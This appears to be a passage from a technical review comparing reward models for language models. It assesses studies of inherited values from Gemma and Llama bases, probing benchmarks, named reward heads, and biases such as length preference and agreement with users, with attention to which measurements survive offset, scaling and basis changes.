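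Reward models with different hidden states can still be compared by how they score the same text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten leading open models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which came to about 256,000 answers for each Gemma-based model and 128,000 for each Llama-based one.

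A shared list of words works as a set of common coordinates. Each model becomes a list of scores,

(r(x, word 1), r(x, word 2), …, r(x, word N)),

in which the tenth entry, say, always belongs to the same word, unlike the tenth entry of a hidden state. A change of basis leaves the list alone, and replacing the scores with ranks removes offsets and scale.

Whether two models shared a base accounted for 27% of the variation in how much their token rankings differed. This result holds under all these transformations. But ten models form only 45 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in nine of them. The base models also differed in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one had more than 8 billion.

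Christian and colleagues also report that the models distinguish more finely among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones. This finding depends on the spacing between scores as well as their ranks. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant would not change it, but an increasing function that compresses high scores and spreads out low ones could reverse it. Such a function would not change which response scores best, but it would change the preference probabilities that the model predicts.

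Differences between tokenisers complicate the comparison. The top 1% of tokens ends at about rank 2,560 in Gemma's vocabulary but 1,280 in Llama's, so ranks are comparable only within a shared list. The vocabularies also contain separate tokens for the same word with different capitals or spacing. Several of the highest-scoring answers for one small Gemma-based model were versions of "love", so a count of top answers partly measures how many versions of a word the vocabulary contains. Comparing only tokens found in both vocabularies solves part of the problem, but it may favour common words, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens.

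One-word answers are also unlike most of the responses that reward models are trained on. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they used an optimiser to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, which suggests that the results aren't limited to single words. But the optimiser's answers may still be very different from what a policy would write.

### How much comes from the base model

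In their 2026 study of inherited values, Christian and colleagues replaced the full vocabulary with words that psychologists had sorted by theme. One list contained 263 words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". They tested the same ten models on 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the typical rank of each group of words.

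When the prompts asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models leaned towards agency and the Gemma-based ones towards communion. Asking for the worst thing reversed the pattern. This is a useful control, because a model that simply favoured certain words would rank them highly whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The Llama-based models leaned towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten best answers contained, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

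Offsets, scaling and changes of basis don't affect these results, which use only the ranks within each prompt. However, the 27 positive prompts combine three adjectives, three endings and three ways of asking for a single word, so they are close paraphrases of one another. Consistent results across them show that wording matters little, but not that the difference would appear in answers to other questions, such as those about careers or medical decisions.

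The base models had the same tendencies before any reward training. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned probabilities to agency and communion nouns in the same pattern, both in their pretrained versions and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model. The reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 under a KL penalty is

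r(x, y) = c(x) + β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two models' probabilities for the answer y. The prompt offset c(x) is arbitrary, as usual, and doesn't affect how answers rank.

Tokens that neither model would ever produce dominate this ranking, because the logarithm of a tiny probability can be very large in magnitude. So the team multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. In the new ranking of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" came first for Llama and "Love" came ahead of only a Markdown symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

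The weighting makes the result easier to interpret, but the order is no longer invariant, since adding a constant to every log ratio before weighting would change it. The weighted score therefore describes how two models' answers differ, and works only with c(x) fixed at zero. It also grows with the probability a model assigns to its most likely answer, which may partly explain why the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" tended to increase with model size.

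Existing reward models can differ in many ways besides their base model. To control for this, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing.

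The team trained further models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. As the amount of data grew, the difference between Gemma and Llama shrank, and it largely disappeared at around 100,000 pairs. The source of the data had little effect. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and the gap between it and the Llama model persisted at the largest amount of data.

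Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The developer deliberately preserved the base models' ability to generate text, which may also have preserved their values. Christian and colleagues may also have limited how much their own models could change, because they trained small add-on matrices (a method called LoRA) instead of all the weights. Full training might remove more of the difference with the same data. The 100,000-pair figure is best read as a result for two small models, one training method and one pair of values.

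### Named heads and probes

Named outputs might serve as common coordinates for comparing reward models, as shared input words can. ArmoRM scores qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity separately, then combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. If each name accurately describes what its score measures, one could compare ArmoRM's verbosity score with another model's.

An informal 2026 test measured how often individual reward heads gave a higher score to the response people preferred. The verbosity head did so on only 39% of 800 ordinary preference pairs, but on pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity, it scored the more verbose response higher 95% of the time. People often prefer the shorter answer, so the 39% doesn't show that the head is mislabelled. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head scored the more helpful response higher only 67%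 of the time, so its name is a weaker guide to what it measures. These percentages don't depend on each head's offset or scale.

In the same test, a linear probe could predict from the hidden state whether a head's score was high or low. This is almost guaranteed, because each head's score is a linear function of that hidden state. The heads' weight vectors were also nearly perpendicular, which was taken to show that the network underneath causes the correlations between their scores. But those angles depend on the basis, and nearly perpendicular vectors are normal in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The correlation between two heads' scores depends on both their weights and the covariance of the hidden states, and there is no basis-independent way to say how much each contributes. The test covered only one model, and would need to be repeated on another before the two models' named scores could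 be compared.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to compare reward models. Its benchmark, MRMBench, trains a linear classifier on each model's final hidden states to recognise six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. This is a sound comparison in principle, because the best accuracy a linear probe can reach is the same in every basis, so the models' coordinates don't need to match.

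In practice the probes may stop well short of their best accuracy. Huo and colleagues trained each one for a single pass over the data, roughly 75 to 115 updates, with one of three small learning rates. With so little training, a probe's accuracy can depend on the norm of the hidden states, because each update changes the probe's output more when the norm is larger. Doubling all the hidden states and halving the reward head's weights would leave every score the same but could change the benchmark result.

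The results contain a sign of this problem. On the easier version of the benchmark, the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM and RM-Gemma-2B have nearly the same six accuracies, in a different order: 54.5%, 71.7%, 74.5%, about 72.5%, 90.9% and 82.2%. Several other models also score exactly 90.9% on complexity. The most likely explanation is that these probes always predicted the most common label, and that UltraRM's last five results were shifted one column to the left, which put the helpfulness figure under verbosity. If so, a probe can average 74.4% without using the hidden states, which is higher than the 71.8% average of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the benchmark's baselines.

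Huo and colleagues also found that scores on the harder version predicted how well policies trained with a reward model performed, with correlations above 0.8 for every quality. They trained ten reward models for this, using five amounts of preference data with each of two base models. Anything that improves with more data would correlate with policy performance in such a group, so the result doesn't establish that the probes measure what makes a reward model useful. Even a perfect probe would show what information a reward head could use, which may differ from what the actual head uses.

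Their second method, which works only within one model, measures the Euclidean distance from a response's hidden state to the centres of clusters for each quality, and treats a large distance as a warning that the score is unreliable. Ignoring responses more than 140 units from every centre raised a trained policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while ignoring the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54.3%. The method can thus be useful for the model on which they tuned it, but the 140-unit threshold can't be carried over to another reward model, or to the same model with its hidden states doubled.

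### Biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared five reward models, mainly by their choices. Three came from Skywork's second generation and shared a training method but had different base models. The fourth, from AllenAI, had the same base model as one of Skywork's, Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth was an older and weaker model based on DeBERTa.

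Researchers tested five reward models for length bias by giving them wrong and correct answers to school maths problems, with each correct answer in two versions, one averaging 171 words and the other 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. The DeBERTa model preferred it more often when it was long, while several newer models preferred it more often when it was short. Because these biases run in opposite directions, a correction that helps one model could harm another. All five models also penalised hedging. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

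In another test, the question included an answer suggested by the user. The table shows how often each model then preferred a response that agreed with the user.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
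| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The two models built on Llama-3.1-8B differ by 27.5 points when the user is wrong, but Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter models, which have different bases, differ by only 7.1. Preference training thus seems to matter more than the base model for this bias, whereas Christian and colleagues found values inherited from the base model. The two findings are compatible, since preference data often contain correct and incorrect answers but probably contain little about whether love is greater than freedom.

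The percentages don't depend on offsets, scale or basis, but they do depend on the coverage distribution, which differed between models. Fein and colleagues tested each model only on questions it answered correctly without a suggestion. This keeps ignorance from being counted as flattery, but it means a weak model was tested on a different and probably easier set of questions than a strong one. Using only questions that all five models answered correctly would make the comparison cleaner.

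Some of the study's other measurements are less suitable for comparing models:

| Measurement | Prompt offset | Positive scaling | Change of basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a model prefers the correct answer | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Correlation between score and length within each prompt | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Correlation between score and writing style across all prompts | can change | ignores | ignores |
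| Accuracy after removing a probe's direction | ignores | ignores | can change |

For the style measurement, Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model favours text that resembles a particular language model's writing. They calculated how much more likely each of 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts was under one language model than under a group of others, then correlated this relative likelihood with the reward scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

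Because the calculation pools all the prompts, offsets alone could create such a correlation. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a coding question highly, and one language model assigns especially high probability to code. The scores would then correlate with that model's style even if the reward model didn't favor it among answers to the same question. Removing the offsets might not suit every use, since *Poolwise* found that they carry some information about quality. But a claim that the reward model prefers a style should hold among responses to the same prompt. The data contain two responses to each prompt, so one could test this by correlating the difference in score with the difference in style.

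Fein and colleagues correlated score and answer length separately for each of 512 prompts, using 64 candidate answers per prompt. The average size of the correlation was 0.10, and their correction reduced it to 0.04.

The correction finds the average difference between hidden states with and without a feature such as verbosity, then removes that direction from every hidden state. It depends on the basis in the same way as Liu and colleagues' edits to reward heads. Each direction is also specific to one model. In a test of whether models favour confident wording only when an answer is correct, removing the direction completely raised the relevant correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama model. Fein and colleagues classify flattery as a complex bias because removing its direction also reduced agreement with users who were right.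 That result is specific to this correction in these coordinates, and a projection that accounts for the covariance of the hidden states might behave differently.

### Comparing the hidden states directly

None of these studies compares two reward models' hidden states using CKA or Procrustes alignment, or matches their sparse features. Sun and colleagues came closest, applying one dictionary of features to six reward models descended from the same Llama model.

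Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a model that might make such comparisons easier. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's middle layer, then froze the part that detects features and trained a reward head to read those features directly. The score is

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ its weight. One feature, for example, responds to calculations and programming and has a weight of 0.0008. Freezing the detector also limits the choice of basis. If someone rotated the hidden states beneath it without changing the detector, different features would become active and the scores would change.

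Zhang and colleagues used these features to explain and adjust individual reward models. If two reward models shared one frozen detector, their weights would refer to the same numbered features, and comparing the weights could show which features each model rewards more. But a feature might not keep its meaning, because the layers below the detector continue to train and could learn to activate it for something new. One would therefore need to check that the same responses activate the feature in both models.

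A comparison of this kind could help explain the results on inherited values. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma and Llama rank the same words differently. We can't tell from the scores whether the models represent those words differently or represent them similarly but weight their features differently.
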